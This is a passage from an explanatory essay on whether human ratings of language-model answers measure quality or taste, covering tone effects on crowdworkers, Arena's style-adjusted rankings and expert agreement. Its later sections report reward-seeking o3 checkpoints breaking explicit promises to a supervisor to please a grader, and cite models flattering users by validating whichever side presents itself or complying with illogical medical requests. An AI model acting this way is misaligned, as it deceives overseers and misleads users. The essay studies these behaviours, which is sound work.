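Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested the effect of tone by giving language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowdworkers looked for factual errors in the responses, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 themselves. The crowdworkers missed errors overall, and more of them in assertive responses. They also thought the cautious responses had more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer. The cautious responses were shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

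A separate group rated overall quality, and responses that seemed more assertive tended to get higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. That correlation doesn't show which caused the other, since good answers may also sound more confident. The comparison of error counts is better evidence, because tone influenced the crowdworkers' answers to a factual question.

Later studies also found that confident wording affects trust. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found this overreliance in more than one language. In an experiment from *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people judged whether a partner had placed a puzzle piece correctly, using only the partner's messages. Hedged messages lowered the partner's apparent confidence from 85.5 to 58.5 out of 100. People accepted slightly fewer correct moves, 73.7% instead of 79.0%,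 but became better at telling correct moves from wrong ones. A labeller who penalises hedging may therefore be rejecting useful information.

Chatbot Arena's operators dealt with style statistically. Arena added it to the Bradley–Terry formula, so that

log-odds that A beats B = s(A) − s(B) + β × (difference in style)

The style term is a sum over features, each with its own β. In the first version, LMSYS (2024), which then ran the site, adjusted for answer length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a second leaderboard that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time.

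Length matters most. In a later version that included tone and emoji, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* gives length a coefficient of 0.238, more than five times the size of any other. If two models were otherwise equal, the one whose answers were longer by one unit on Arena's scale would win 56% of votes, an advantage of about 41 rating points. The coefficient was only 0.141 among SciArena's researchers, but expertise doesn't remove the effect. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that a difference in length changed the win rate by 21.4% in comparisons of answers to research questions.

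The change in Arena's rankings shows that the original scores partly reflected style, but it doesn't show which ranking is better. A longer answer may contain padding or useful detail, and the regression subtracts the average effect of both. If the score is meant to record taste, the adjustment also removes something voters wanted. Hosking and colleagues' experiment is more informative about quality because they could compare how tone affected the crowdworkers' judgments with the actual number of errors.

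### Do experts agree because they trained together?

Experts may agree because they had similar teachers. Writing programmes teach people to avoid clichés and ornate phrases, so their graduates would probably reject the same passages even if nothing were objectively wrong with them. Physicists also learn from the same textbooks. Agreement among experts therefore doesn't by itself show that they are right.

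Experts can sometimes show their knowledge in ways that shared training doesn't explain. The specialists in TheoPhysEval gave up answers they had worked out themselves, although their training and pride would have favoured keeping them. Some problems also required solving equations numerically, a calculation that anyone with the right program can repeat. Experts who learned to make the same mistake could still agree, but the mistake would eventually show up when someone compared their results with an experiment or a working machine.

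The reply is weaker for fiction. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports that experts changed their verdict after researchers trained AI models further on particular authors' books, and that both experts and lay readers then preferred the AI writing. The gap between the two groups on writing quality shrank from 38.7 to 6.7 percentage points. The experts' preferences shifted much more than the lay readers', possibly because the extra training had removed clichés and awkward phrases. This shift suggests that the experts had been responding to real features of the text. But Bradley's trained tasters could also detect differences between foods, and that didn't make them authorities on which food was nicer. No outside result shows that a phrase most readers enjoy makes a story worse.

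### When a model is trained to please its grader

The difference between approval and quality matters more once a model is trained against the score, because training then reinforces anything that raises approval. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies reward-seeking models, which represent what their grader rewards and act accordingly. The grader could be a reward model, a set of automatic tests or a monitor. As long as the grader rewards what the developer intended, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that follows the developer's intentions. High scores can't distinguish the two, for much the same reason that a good fit can't distinguish quality from taste.

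The researchers therefore trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader and the developer disagreed. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and the other copy's implied the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

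They tested two checkpoints, saved early and late in a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. These are the percentages of trials in which each broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The difference in log-odds grew from about 0.75 to 4.2, so the later checkpoint was much more sensitive to what the grader supposedly wanted. The researchers checked the method on three other models, each trained to please one of the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified which one each model had learned to please. The o3 results come from coding environments and unfinished models, so they don't show how often released assistants behave this way.

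A reward-seeking model will exploit flaws in how a score measures quality. If the score is supposed to measure taste, it still matters whose taste it is. Højmark and colleagues also tested choices with no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. On average, the o3 checkpoints increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over the users', even though the users would have to read the code.

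### A proof, medical advice, a poem and a moral question

The case that a reward score tracks quality is strongest for proofs, because a proof is either valid or invalid and experts who disagree can look for the faulty step. TheoPhysEval tested calculations, not proofs, but its corrections happened in much the same way. An ordinary labeller's choice still isn't necessarily reliable, since a confident and well-presented proof may contain an error that takes a day to find.

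Medical advice also has a factual core, because a dose can be dangerous even if every labeller approves of it. Approval is a poor guide to the facts if patients and labellers can't check them. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites a study in which models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time. The evidence therefore favours treating medical accuracy as quality and checking it against clinicians' judgement and patients' outcomes. But two well-informed patients may reasonably choose different treatments if one cares more about living longer and the other about avoiding side effects.

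For a poem, the evidence favors reading the score as a measure of taste. In the fiction experiments, changing the judges could reverse the verdict, and general readers hardly agreed with one another. Trained readers' agreement is some evidence that they share a standard, and a developer who wants to meet that standard can reasonably treat some of their verdicts as better informed than others. It is much harder to show that a general reader who prefers the other poem is mistaken. Some facts can still be checked, such as whether a requested sonnet has fourteen lines.

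On a contested moral question, the scores are best read as a record of labellers' attitudes, at least when the labellers have a settled view. The paper on Hofstadter–Möbius loops also cites evidence that models validate both sides of a moral conflict, depending on whose perspective the user presents. If two people in a quarrel each give a high rating to a response that says they were right and the other was wrong, the ratings can't both be accurate estimates of who was at fault. Moral questions may still have right answers that people get wrong, but no experiment here has an independent moral outcome to test the score against.
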